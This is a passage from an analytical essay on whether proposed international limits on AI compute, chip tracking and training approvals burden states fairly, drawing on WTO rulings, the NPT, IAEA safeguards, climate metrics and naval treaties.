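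Without waiting for the law, Nvidia said on November 30 that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the Commerce Department uses the records in its audits and that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far. The tool is free, Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The main burden is that the cloud companies are giving a foreign government's auditors a continuing record of their hardware, and their own governments had no part in the decision.

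### Who can switch the chips off?

China has objected most openly to tracking. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In the following weeks, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20.

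The published versions of the Chip Security Act deal with locating chips, which is much less intrusive than disabling them. But a buyer may have trouble confirming that a chip's built-in software does only what the seller says. A government that runs hospitals or air defenses on imported chips therefore has reason to worry about a hidden shutdown function, even if none exists.

The draft by Scher and colleagues lists remote shutdown among the methods that inspectors may use. It would let the Executive Council disable chips when nobody can verify compliance. Council decisions generally require consensus, so China and the United States could each presumably block a shutdown of chips on their own territory. Kenya couldn't block one, but it would have some protection because the United States and China would both have to agree before its chips were disabled. If the United States alone controlled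 the shutdown function, it could disable them without any other government's agreement.

Importing governments have said less in public about location tracking, but some have introduced their own controls on chips. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship advanced American AI chips, with at least 30 days' notice, twice the period in the draft treaty. But Malaysian officials decide under Malaysian law, which suggests that a government may accept close control of chips more readily when it makes the decisions itself.

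The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which Belfield thought might chafe at foreign conditions, have both accepted some in return for large supplies of chips. In May 2025, when the Emirates agreed with the United States to build a large AI campus, it promised to align its security rules more closely with American ones and prevent the diversion of chips. That November, the Commerce Department approved the sale of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, up to 35,000 each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

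### What importers could get in return

Supporters of tracking argue that it would make supply more secure. If the United States could confirm that chips stayed where they were supposed to, it would have less reason to refuse sales to countries that smugglers might use as a route to China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says verification would allow American companies to export more chips. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that supporters think would benefit.

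The Gulf deals make this argument plausible, but those states could afford very large orders and negotiate directly with Washington. A small importer would have to rely on the general rule, and the descriptions and published extracts of the Chip Security Act contain no commitment to approve more sales. The draft treaty goes further by including a presumption of approval for chip transfers between parties.

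Even an importer that met every registration requirement might find few chips for sale. The draft lets the Executive Council limit the world's annual production to what is needed to replace aging chips and allow "modest expansion". If chips last four years, replacing a stock of 44 million H100-equivalents would take 11 million a year. If the council set production 10% above that, only 1.1 million would be left for growth. States other than the United States and China have about 8 million now, so even if they received all the extra chips, their stock would grow by 14% in the first year, compared with recent world growth of 2.6-fold a year.

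Importers also have a reason to want the largest owners in the registry. Epoch AI data in the survey by Koopmanschap and Barten link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to particular companies and another 1.12 million to China. Smaller companies and unknown owners have the remaining 3.36 million. The biggest companies' approximate totals are therefore already public, but other states can't check what those companies do with their chips. The draft treaty would require the United States and China to declare their clusters and admit inspectors. American export tracking places no similar requirements on data centers in the United States. An importer that expects its chips to be tracked anyway may therefore prefer the treaty, despite its heavier paperwork, because the largest owners would have to register too.

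## When is an unequal burden unfair?

An AI limit will burden some states more than others, but that alone doesn't make it unfair, because a rule against a dangerous activity must fall more heavily on states that do more of it. It is hard to tell such a rule from one that holds rivals back. Trade tribunals have faced this problem for decades. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may not use taxes or regulations to protect their own products from competing imports, and a government that wants to do so anyway has good reason to write a law that mentions no country.

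### Chile's tax on spirits

In 1997, Chile passed a law to tax spirits by alcohol content and price. The European Communities complained that it protected pisco, a Chilean spirit. The case reached the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals on points of law, and its ruling, the WTO's *Chile* (1999), gives these figures:

| Alcohol content | Tax rate | Share of Chilean output | Share of imports |
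|---|---|---|---|
| 35 degrees or less | 27% | About 75% | Under 5% |
| Between 35 and 39 degrees | Rises 4 points per degree | Very little | Very little |
| Over 39 degrees | 47% | Under 25% | Over 95% |

Weighted by volume, the average rate was at most about 32% for Chilean spirits and at least 46% for imports.

Chile replied that spirits of the same strength were taxed at the same rate wherever they came from, and that foreign distillers were free to make weaker drinks. It also pointed out that 63% of the spirits in the top band were Chilean. That is compatible with the table, because Chile imported so little. Suppose shops sold 900 Chilean bottles and 100 imported ones, and the top band contained 180 of the Chilean bottles and 95 of the imports. Chilean spirits would make up about two-thirds of that band, although four out of five Chilean bottles fell outside it.

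The Appellate Body rejected the comparison within bands. Chile had not appealed the finding that all these spirits compete with one another, whatever their strength, so the judges compared all imports with all Chilean spirits.

A heavier tax on imports broke the rules only if it also protected domestic producers, and the judges looked for evidence of this in the tax's structure. About half of Chile's output had exactly 35 degrees of alcohol, the highest strength before the rate began to rise. The rate stopped rising at the strength where most imports began. Only about 5% of spirits fell in between, so the law worked almost as if it had just two rates. A spirit of 60 degrees was taxed at the same rate as one of 40, even though the tax was supposed to discourage drinking.

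Chile named that aim and three others, including steady revenue, but declined to explain how the tax's design served them. The judges looked for the tax's purpose in its design, without trying to find out what individual legislators had wanted or asking whether the tax was necessary. Without an explanation from Chile, they found it very hard to avoid concluding that the tax protected Chilean producers.

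Chile's earlier taxes had openly discriminated against imports, but the judges also refused to count this against the new law, because doing so would come close to presuming bad faith. Chile could not defend itself by pointing to the small volume of imports either, since past protection might have caused it. In 2001, Chile published a law that would gradually move all alcoholic drinks to a single tax rate of 27%, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS87*.

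### The American ban on clove cigarettes

A safety rule can hurt imports for a good reason, because the foreign product may be more dangerous. A separate WTO agreement covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules about a product's characteristics or how producers make it. The Appellate Body explained how to judge these regulations in *United States* (2012).

A tribunal first asks whether the regulation puts imports at a disadvantage compared with similar domestic products. If it does, the tribunal asks whether the disadvantage "stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction". To answer, it examines how the regulation is designed and how it works in practice, and in particular whether the regulation is even-handed.

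The case concerned a 2009 American law that banned flavored cigarettes to reduce smoking among young people. The law covered clove cigarettes but exempted menthol. Nearly all imported clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. Menthol cigarettes made up about 26% of the American market, and most were American-made.

The Appellate Body accepted the aim of the law and asked why clove cigarettes were a problem. Their flavor masks the harshness of tobacco, which makes it easier to start smoking. Menthol does the same. The United States argued that a menthol ban would create a black market and burden the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because nicotine causes the addiction and smokers could still get it from regular cigarettes.

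The United States therefore lost, though it could still ban clove cigarettes if it did so even-handedly. It kept the menthol exemption and settled with Indonesia in 2014, and Indonesia did not regain its US market.

*More from Rob Howse on the Clove Cigarettes Case* (Howse 2012) suggests that the ruling shifts the burden of proof once a complaining state shows that a rule has a very lopsided effect. The state that made the rule then has to show that a legitimate distinction explains the effect. This would be hard to show for an AI limit, because nobody can predict with much confidence how dangerous a model will be from its training compute.

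### Reasons for asking some states to bear more

These rulings help detect a biased rule, but they don't explain how states should divide the burden of averting a common danger. Writers on climate change have worked on that question for longer. Shue (1999) defends three principles in *Global environment and international inequality*.

The first is about contribution to the problem. A party that has gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should bear extra burdens, at least large enough to cancel that advantage. Shue thinks it would be wrong to punish early factory owners for global warming, because they knew nothing about it, but not wrong to hold industrial countries responsible for the damage.

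This principle needs some adapting for AI, since the worst harms haven't happened. Negotiators can instead compare the risk that each state's developers are creating now, which people elsewhere haven't consented to either. On that basis, the United States should give up the most, followed by China.

The second principle is ability to pay. Shue imagines three parties with incomes of 90, 30 and 9 units, each needing 7.5 to survive. If each contributes a third, they are left with 60, 20 and 6, so only the poorest has too little to survive. Shue therefore prefers rates that rise with wealth. A chip registry would have the opposite effect, because a small importer would pay far more per chip than the largest owner.

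Under Shue's third principle, a guaranteed minimum, it is unfair to ask people who lack essentials to make sacrifices for a problem that mainly concerns the rich. A ceiling on frontier training would rarely violate this principle, but a tight limit on chips might if it closed the only computing center serving a poor country's hospitals.

Earlier gains may also justify giving a state a larger burden. Shue includes them under contribution, arguing that a child born in Belgium in 1975 benefits from industry that earlier generations built. Edward Page (2011), in *Climatic Justice and Atmospheric Burdens*, treats them as a separate consideration, alongside wealth and historical responsibility. The AI equivalent would be a company that trained powerful models before a treaty and may keep using them. Even if the training was lawful and harmed nobody, the company's home state has gained from the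 years without a limit, which is a reason to ask that state to bear more of the burden.

The term in international law for unequal duties of this kind is "common but differentiated responsibilities". Stone (2004) applies it to shared risks in general, including threats to peace, so it could also cover AI.

In the climate case, Shue's principles all imply that rich industrial states should bear the initial costs. For AI, they are less likely to imply the same answer. The United Arab Emirates is rich but accounts for little frontier training. China has the second-largest AI industry, but its output per person is only about a sixth of America's. A state that built an enormous cluster next year would add a lot of danger despite having gained little beforehand. One sensible division would use contribution to the danger to decide which states must stop training, and ability to pay to decide which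 states fund the inspectors.

### A treaty that is unequal on its face

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 explicitly gives states different obligations. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The five countries that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any, and only they have to accept international safeguards on their nuclear material.

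Every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a right to peaceful nuclear energy and must negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for disarming. Each of the five states it recognizes as nuclear-weapon states can block any amendment, so the other members can't vote to end the distinction between those five and the rest.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967, but a bomb from 1968 is no more destructive than one from 1966. If the danger is the weapon itself, the cutoff has no better basis than the exemption of menthol from the US ban on flavored cigarettes. The contribution principle would also put the heaviest duties on the five states that already had the weapons.

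A better defense is that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The five were not going to disarm in 1968, and a world with thirty nuclear powers would have been more dangerous for everyone, including the states that gave up the option. Christopher Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, says the treaty may be unique in setting a general norm against spreading a weapon while accepting that some powers have it. He doesn't think the inequality is a strong objection. Foreign Policy In Focus quotes him calling an unfair outcome that prevents nuclear horrors "a perfectly good solution".

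That argument justifies starting with two classes of state, but it is a weaker justification for keeping them indefinitely, which the members did in 1995 by extending the treaty with no end date.

Many governments still resent the arrangement. Tannenwald (2013) writes in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that for much of the developing world, the main issue with the nuclear rules is whether they are fair. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the treaty's 2000 review conference, Ajit Kumar Panja, India's minister of state for external affairs, told Parliament in *Regarding Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) Review Conference* that only agreements based on equality and non-discrimination could bring lasting non-proliferation.

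*NPT@50*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, uses archival documents to argue that such idealism also disguised India's pursuit of its national interests. The complaint could still be right, because whether a rule is biased doesn't depend on the motives of those who wrote it or those who object to it.

Nearly every state has joined the NPT, even though it divides them into two classes. The treaty is under strain, but the failure of its latest review conference isn't good evidence against unequal treaties. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so, and that disputed wording about Iran was a major reason. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes all three failures to disputes over a single regional issue.

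### Does the line follow the danger?

No tribunal has judged an AI limit this way, so the analysis below is by analogy. The test for each measure is whether the line between what is allowed and what is forbidden is based on the danger or on the interests of whoever drew it.

The compute ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is reasonably fair, because it would require the largest cuts from American developers and its level is based on a judgment about which models are safe. The treaty's treatment of existing models is harder to defend. An American company could keep running a model trained with 500 times the permitted compute, while no other state could train an equivalent.

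A defender could say that people have used the old model for more than a year and know roughly how it behaves, while a new run might produce something unexpected. This reason concerns danger, and is better than the one the United States had for exempting menthol. But it only justifies keeping the old model in use, and doesn't show that only its present owner should benefit.

The approval rules are closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they give two named states a special role. The United States and China have good reason to inspect each other, but that doesn't explain why a Brazilian university needs permission from both when Brazil has no say over American or Chinese training runs.

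A per-head allowance is a legitimate way to share out ordinary AI services, but training limits based on population don't match the danger from training.

The Chilean case helps to identify a different flaw in allowances based on past use. China's share of the world's chips is small partly because of American export controls. A formula that treated this share as China's natural level would permanently entitle the United States to the advantage those controls created.

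The AI Diffusion rule would have been hard to justify under the same test. It gave Germany nearly free access to American chips and Poland a quota, although both are in the European Union and NATO. If the purpose was to keep chips from reaching China, the United States would have had to show that chips were more likely to get there through Poland than through Germany.

A capability limit in principle follows the danger most closely, since it restricts models for what they can do. If the United States reached the limit first, a legitimate distinction would explain why.

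A floor on pretraining loss could ban GPT-4.5 and allow o3, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The United States drew a similar distinction when it banned clove cigarettes but allowed menthol ones. Both models belong to OpenAI, so the example doesn't show bias toward any state. But such a floor would favor developers that rely on reinforcement learning. If a government proposed it just after its own companies had switched to reinforcement learning, other states could reasonably demand an explanation.

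The draft treaty's chip registry applies the same threshold everywhere, but the clusters above it vary widely in size. On the draft's assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ceiling on training compute, while 100,000 would take about three hours. Small clusters might matter if someone secretly combined them. That is a reason to record them, but not obviously a reason to inspect them as closely as the largest sites.

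The lighter inspections for national security sites match the danger less closely, because an intelligence agency's cluster is at least as worrying as a university's of the same size. The exception protects secrets, and it would most benefit the states with the most secret computing.

American tracking rules cover chips abroad but not those that stay in the United States. This makes some sense if the purpose is to stop smuggling, because a chip in Texas still has to get past export controls before it reaches China. But if the rules are meant to find dangerous training, they miss the country with most of the world's computing power. One draft also let companies headquartered in the United States certify their own chips. To justify this under the clove test, Washington would need evidence that those companies lose fewer chips than their foreign competitors.

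### Trade between products, security between states

A serious objection to the comparison with trade law is that trade law deals with competition between products, while an AI limit concerns security between states. The judges in the Chilean case could assume that whisky and pisco should compete on equal terms, because trade rules exist to ensure that. For AI, equal terms may be the wrong goal. If ten states could build a dangerous system as easily as one, the competition would be fairer but everyone would be less safe. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe might therefore accept a distribution that a trade judge would reject, as Ford does for nuclear weapons.

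The losses also differ, because a distiller can win back customers after a government repeals a bad tax, while a state that falls behind militarily may never recover. The state may therefore care more about its position under a limit than about whether the limit was set in a reasonable place.

Trade law leaves governments more freedom on security than on other matters. The WTO's main agreement on goods lets a state take action it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war. The WTO's Appellate Body also lost the ability to hear appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. States would probably be even less willing to let judges decide how much military computing they may have than to let them rule on trade.

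The method of the two rulings is more useful for AI than their verdicts. Even states that reject equal competition as a goal can compare equally dangerous activities, look for exemptions that the danger doesn't explain, and ask whoever set the threshold for reasons. But those reasons may rest on secret evidence. Chile lost partly because it wouldn't explain the shape of its tax. A government that set an AI threshold in good faith using classified tests might be unable to explain it, and other states would have trouble telling whether it was unable or unwilling.

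## Must a rule that is easy to check be less even-handed?

Negotiators want a treaty's rule to be both measurable and even-handed. A rule is measurable if different inspectors, with access that states would accept, would reach the same finding on compliance. It is even-handed if it burdens states only as unequally as its purpose can justify. The choice between counting compute and testing capability does require trading one quality for the other, but a more measurable rule is not always less even-handed.

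### The argument for a conflict

People want to limit training compute because they fear what a model trained with enough of it might do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they can't predict it before training, so they use compute, which they call only "an available proxy." They think testing the finished model would come too late, because once a dangerous model exists, a treaty has to control its use as well as its training, and that takes more invasive inspections. They also favor a numerical cap because it prevents arguments about what vague wording means.

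A proxy doesn't have to be unfair. If every developer got the same capability from each operation, a cap on operations would be equivalent to a cap on capability. But some developers get more from each operation than others, so the same cap lets them reach different levels of danger.

Suppose again that one state's developers need only a third as much compute as another's. To treat the two states alike, the treaty would have to give the more efficient one a third of the other's limit, and inspectors would have to estimate how efficient each state's developers are. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of *e* in either direction, the limits could give one state an advantage of up to a factor of *e*². With *e* = 2 that is a factor of four, worse than the factor of three the adjustment was supposed to remove. Tailored limits are sure to be more even-handed than a common cap only if *e*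 is below √3, or about 1.7.

That standard is hard to meet, because published estimates of how fast algorithms improve across the whole field differ by a factor of two, and companies guard their own methods closely. The errors might also be self-serving, since each government would want inspectors to underrate its own developers.

### Franck on clear rules and absurd results

Thomas Franck, an international lawyer at New York University, gave the best-known account of why clarity matters in rules between states. His 1988 article *Legitimacy in the International System* starts from the puzzle that states mostly obey international law although hardly anyone can force them to. In his 1990 book *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations*, he answers that some rules exert a "pull toward compliance" because states believe they came about, and operate, through a proper process.

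Franck lists four properties of a rule that strengthen this pull. The first is determinacy, or how clearly the rule sets out what states must do. The others concern its pedigree, its consistency with similar cases, and its place in the wider legal system. When a rule is clear, a state has trouble denying that it broke the rule and can expect others to notice when it complies.

One of Franck's examples is the seabed. A 1958 convention gave coastal states rights out to a depth of 200 meters, or further if the depth allowed them to exploit the resources there, so the boundary moved whenever drilling technology improved. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention gives every coastal state 200 nautical miles where its neighbors' claims leave room, and more where the continental margin extends further. In that case, the outer edge depends on measurements such as sediment thickness, and a commission of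 scientists reviews each claim.

A clear rule can still give absurd results in some cases. Franck calls simple rules that do this "idiot rules", and uses "sophist rules" for refined ones that avoid absurdity through exceptions and standards such as reasonableness. An absurd result weakens a rule's legitimacy because states stop believing that the rule makes sense. But under a refined rule, every state can claim that its own case is the exception. Franck argues that a refined rule can still be determinate if it has an interpreter whom the parties accept.

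His later book, *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* (1995), adds that fairness has two parts, legitimacy and distributive justice (who gets what), and that these can conflict. States may faithfully follow a rule because it is clear and old, even as its results grow less just.

The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both kinds of rule. It defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test. It therefore adds a presumption that any unauthorized AI development that breaks the treaty's limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. If a group of hospitals used 2 × 10^24 FLOP without permission to train a model that reads tumor scans, they would be legally presumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

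The technical body can avoid most such absurdities by making exceptions, and it can halt an approved training run that shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". These powers make the rule more sensible, but they require the trusted interpreter that Franck describes. The United States and China appoint the head of the technical body, so a developer in Brazil might trust the 10^24 threshold more than it trusts those two governments.

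### From counting nuclear material to judging states

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, has tried both approaches. From the late 1980s, its inspectors followed the Safeguards Criteria, which set how often and how thoroughly to check each type of facility according to the amount and type of nuclear material there. The agency's aim was to detect the loss of roughly a bomb's worth of material in time to react. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives the deadlines:

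- One month for material that could go into a weapon fairly directly, such as separated plutonium
- Three months for the same kind of material in used reactor fuel, which is highly radioactive
- One year for material that needs much more processing, such as low-enriched uranium

The required chance of detection was 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. The criteria assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into weapons material. A country with no known way to extract plutonium from used fuel therefore faced the same three-month deadline as Japan, which had an extraction plant.

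The agency concentrated its inspections where it had the most nuclear material to check. Japan, Germany and Canada had large nuclear industries and no nuclear weapons, so all their nuclear material was open to inspection. Accounts of the period usually put their combined share of the agency's inspection effort at more than half. The nuclear-weapon states had even more material, but they had to admit inspectors only to facilities that they had volunteered and the agency had selected.

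This was not obviously unfair to Japan, because separated plutonium is dangerous whoever owns it, and the rule would have applied equally to any other non-nuclear-weapon state with the same plants. The greater failure was in Iraq, where inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, the agency had concentrated on declared material because it expected any secret program to have links to the declared one. Iraq's had no obvious links. The count of declared material was accurate, but it didn't cover the most dangerous activity.

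The IAEA responded by looking at each state as a whole. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The agency then began writing an individual plan for each state. Analysts work out every technically plausible route by which the state could get weapons material. One route might run from used fuel through a secret reprocessing plant to plutonium metal. The analysts then decide which steps are most important to detect and choose inspections accordingly. The agency insists that this analysis involves no judgment of a state's intentions.

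The agency first developed such plans for states where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. By 2014, 53 of these states had one, including Japan, Germany and Canada. By the end of 2018 the agency had developed plans for 130 states, which held 97% of the nuclear material in states with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019).

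### What Russia objected to

Several governments were suspicious of the change. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that Russia in particular had been asking since 2012 whether information from third parties would make inspections biased and subjective. Berdennikov (2014) makes the complaint most fully in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, a speech to a safeguards conference in Vienna.

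Berdennikov praised the old criteria for being "by nature resistant to political or other extraneous considerations". They were the same for all states with the same legal obligations, whatever their alliances or political systems. The new approach might save money, but it made inspections "prone to politicization". Berdennikov feared that they could be used to pressure some countries and reward others for their loyalty.

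The agency uses six factors to tailor its plans, and Berdennikov objected to three. Two are how well a state cooperates and the agency's past experience there, which Berdennikov called subjective because they rest on the opinion of the agency's staff. The third is a state's nuclear fuel cycle and "related technical capabilities", and Berdennikov said almost anything could count as a related capability. Russia also wanted the agency to disclose where outside information came from and defend it in open discussion before the board. Otherwise a hostile intelligence service could plant a false allegation, and the accused state might never learn who had made it.

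Russia has nuclear weapons, so it wasn't protecting its own civilian plants from heavier inspections, but that doesn't make the objection wrong. The cooperation factor is a real problem. The Belfer Center analysis acknowledges that some states suspect the agency of Western bias and may be reluctant to cooperate even when they have nothing to hide. Their reluctance then counts against them, which confirms their suspicion.

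The agency's defenders have two good replies. Inspectors still count material, and the agency uses other information mainly to decide where to look. A state can also easily disprove a false tip about a particular place by letting inspectors visit. This works less well when a tip names no place, and a state that had to open a military site after every rumor would bear a burden even if it was always innocent.

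The IAEA also said the new approach was meant to make better use of inspections within each state, "not to shift verification effort from one group of States to another". Outsiders can't easily check this, because each plan is an internal document. Under the old criteria, any government that knew what a plant contained could work out roughly how closely inspectors should watch it. The new approach may catch more cheating, but states are less able to tell whether inspectors are treating them alike. Negotiators of an AI treaty would face the same choice, and a small state might care more about being able to check the inspectors than about catching every violation.

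The dispute continued at the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where Russia still described the state-level plans as "merely an experiment", to last until the agency's board had received and considered a full report (Kondratenkov, in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). No one has published a before-and-after comparison of inspection effort by country that would show whether the new plans favor anyone. But the case does support Franck's point that a refined rule needs an interpreter whom the parties accept. Some members didn't trust the agency with this much discretion even after it had inspected nuclear plants for decades, and a new AI agency would start with no record at all.

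### A more accurate measure that favored big emitters

Climate policy shows that a measure does not always get fairer as it gets closer to the real harm, although the argument that easily checked rules are less even-handed assumes it does. Governments add up different greenhouse gases by converting them into the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Under the standard conversion, which compares the warming effect of each gas over 100 years, a ton of methane counts as about 28 tons of carbon dioxide.

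The standard conversion of methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent is crude, because methane breaks down after about 12 years while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. A cattle herd of constant size keeps the amount of methane in the air, and the warming it causes, roughly constant, but a power station that burns the same amount of coal every year adds more warming each year. Carbon Brief's explainer *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2025) cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's finding that the conversion overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new source by a factor of four to five over the first 20 years.

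In 2016, climate scientists including Myles Allen of Oxford proposed an alternative, now called GWP*, that follows temperature more closely. It converts the change in methane emissions instead of their level:

Carbon dioxide equivalent per year = (change in methane over 20 years ÷ 20) × 28 × 100

A country whose methane emissions fell from 10 million to 9 million tons over 20 years would get a credit of 140 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. A country whose emissions rose from 1 million to 2 million tons would get a charge of 140 million, though it still emitted less than a quarter as much. Under the standard factor, the first country's methane would count as 252 million tons and the second's as 56 million.

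Rogelj and Schleussner (2019), in *Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics at country level*, applied both methods to real emissions in 2015. These are some of their results for methane, in tons of carbon dioxide equivalent per person:

| Country | Standard factor | GWP* |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Australia | 4.8 | −2.2 |
| Ireland | 3.2 | −2.1 |
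| United States | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| Brazil | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| China | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| India | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Australia emitted four times as much methane per person as China. Under GWP*, Australia would get a credit against its carbon dioxide, while China's total would nearly double. Rogelj and Schleussner call this grandfathering, because GWP* counts only the change from each country's own past emissions. They accept that GWP* is better science for the world as a whole, but conclude that nobody should use it to compare countries.

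They also tried to repair it by starting every country from an equal share per person. New Zealand's methane could then count for more than 40 tons per person. But the result depended heavily on arbitrary choices, such as whether to measure the change over 20 years or one. *Comment on ‘Unintentional unfairness when applying new greenhouse gas emissions metrics’* (Cain et al., 2021) disputed the study, and Rogelj and Schleussner published a rebuttal.

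Allen argues that a metric doesn't determine what anyone should do. Allen told Dwyer that a country that got rich by burning coal and then stops can call itself climate-neutral, although the warming it caused remains. A methane source that shrinks by 3% a decade is in the same position as far as temperature is concerned. The physics is correct, but the first country had to give up all its carbon dioxide emissions to get there, while the country with the methane source can keep most of its cattle.

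The metric has affected government decisions. In October 2025, New Zealand lowered its target for cutting farm methane by 2050 from 24–47% to 14–24%, in line with the idea that its herds should cause no additional warming. Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math* reports that a similar target in Ireland would allow an extra 9 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2031 and 2035. In May 2026, 42 scientists and other academics warned against using the metric this way (University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane*, 2026). They said that the targets entrench "historical privilege" (Agriland's *Scientists express ‘concern’ about ‘misuse of new approaches to methane’*).

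Both methods use the same reported tons of methane, and an inspector with twenty years of records could check either. The new metric was therefore about as easy to verify as the old one, but it was more accurate and less even-handed. The bias came from the choice of baseline. An AI limit that restricts new training but not finished models has a similar baseline, since it counts only what a state adds.

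### Why discretion can be worse than a count

A refined rule that depends on someone's judgment is only as fair as the person or committee making the judgment. According to the Belfer Center analysis, for example, it was obvious for more than three years that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's director general left the decision to the agency's board, whose member governments hoped for a negotiated settlement, and the board did not make the finding until the end of 2005.

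Partly because of the delay, Israel bombed a secret reactor in Syria in 2007 instead of reporting it. It didn't want its security to depend on an uncertain process at the agency. A rule that automatically referred every violation would have been cruder but harder to manipulate.

A fixed number can be biased too, as Chile's tax on spirits was, but everyone can see the bias, and a state can object before signing. When officials decide case by case, a state they rule against may not know how they treated others. It would have to compare many decisions to show a pattern, and much of the evidence would be secret.

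This is why weak states have reason to prefer fixed rules. Large states can press for a favorable interpretation each time a question comes up, while small states usually can't, and their best argument is often the text itself. Under the MIRI draft, a Brazilian laboratory can train below 10^22 FLOP without asking anyone, and neither power can withdraw that right in an individual case.

There is little direct evidence on what weak states prefer, and their preference surely depends on the rule. A poor country gains nothing from a fixed formula that gives it almost no chips. The Montreal Protocol's per-head threshold suggests that such countries most prefer an exception defined by a number, so that they don't have to ask for it.

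### Where the AI measures stand

The ratings below are judgments based on the burdens and methods of inspection in each proposal. No one has tested these measures on real states.

| Measure | Measurability | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling on training compute | Fairly high for large sites | Medium |
| Chip registry with a low threshold | High for large sites, low for small ones | Fairly low |
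| Allowance per head | Fairly high | Medium for everyday use, low for dangerous training |
| Allowance by past use | Fairly low | Low |
| Floor on pretraining loss | Fairly low | Fairly low |
| Limit on test scores | Low | High in principle, medium in practice |
| Approval of each training run | Low | Low |

Compliance with a compute ceiling is relatively easy to measure because chips can't exceed their maximum speed. Two inspectors who agree on how many chips a site has and how long they ran will calculate the same upper limit on the operations performed. They still have to find the site and distinguish training from ordinary use. The ceiling is only moderately even-handed. It restricts the states with the largest training runs most, but it also rewards efficient methods and doesn't restrict models that are already trained.

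Small clusters are the hardest to find, and their owners pay the most per chip to register them. Lowering the registry's size threshold therefore makes the registry harder to check and more burdensome for small importers.

A per-head allowance needs only a census and a count of chips, although neither is perfect. An allowance by past use is harder to check because it depends on old records that states have reasons to falsify, such as those of smuggled chips. It also entitles states with an early lead to keep it. Pretraining loss is little better, since developers can manipulate it and it misses much of what makes models capable.

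Approving runs individually does worst. Two honest inspectors could disagree about the same run, and only two countries have inspectors with a veto. Its advantage is that inspectors might catch a dangerous project that every numerical measure had missed, as the IAEA's old criteria missed Iraq's nuclear weapons program.

Measures that are harder to check are not always fairer. Three of the seven score poorly on both scales, so negotiators could reject those without giving up anything on either. The choice between a compute ceiling and a limit on test scores does involve a trade-off. Test scores come closest to measuring the danger, but they depend on the tasks, the token budget and the skill of the testers, and they are available only after training. A compute ceiling can stop a project before it starts, and inspectors can agree on the arithmetic, but it will let some developers get further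 than others.

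## Can the burden be evened out while the limit stays countable?

Naval negotiators faced this problem in the 1920s. Anyone could count their limit, but it suited one navy better than another, so they tried to correct it with a formula. The formula helped restart their talks, but they mostly left it out of the treaty they signed in 1930.

### Why tons were not enough

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships and battle cruisers by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, a ratio of about 5:5:3:1.7:1.7.

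Even tonnage was measured inconsistently. Braisted (1991) recounts in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* that in 1927 the British revealed they had been using a different definition of the ton. Their battle fleet came to about 604,000 standard tons, so the real ratio was nearer 6:5:3.

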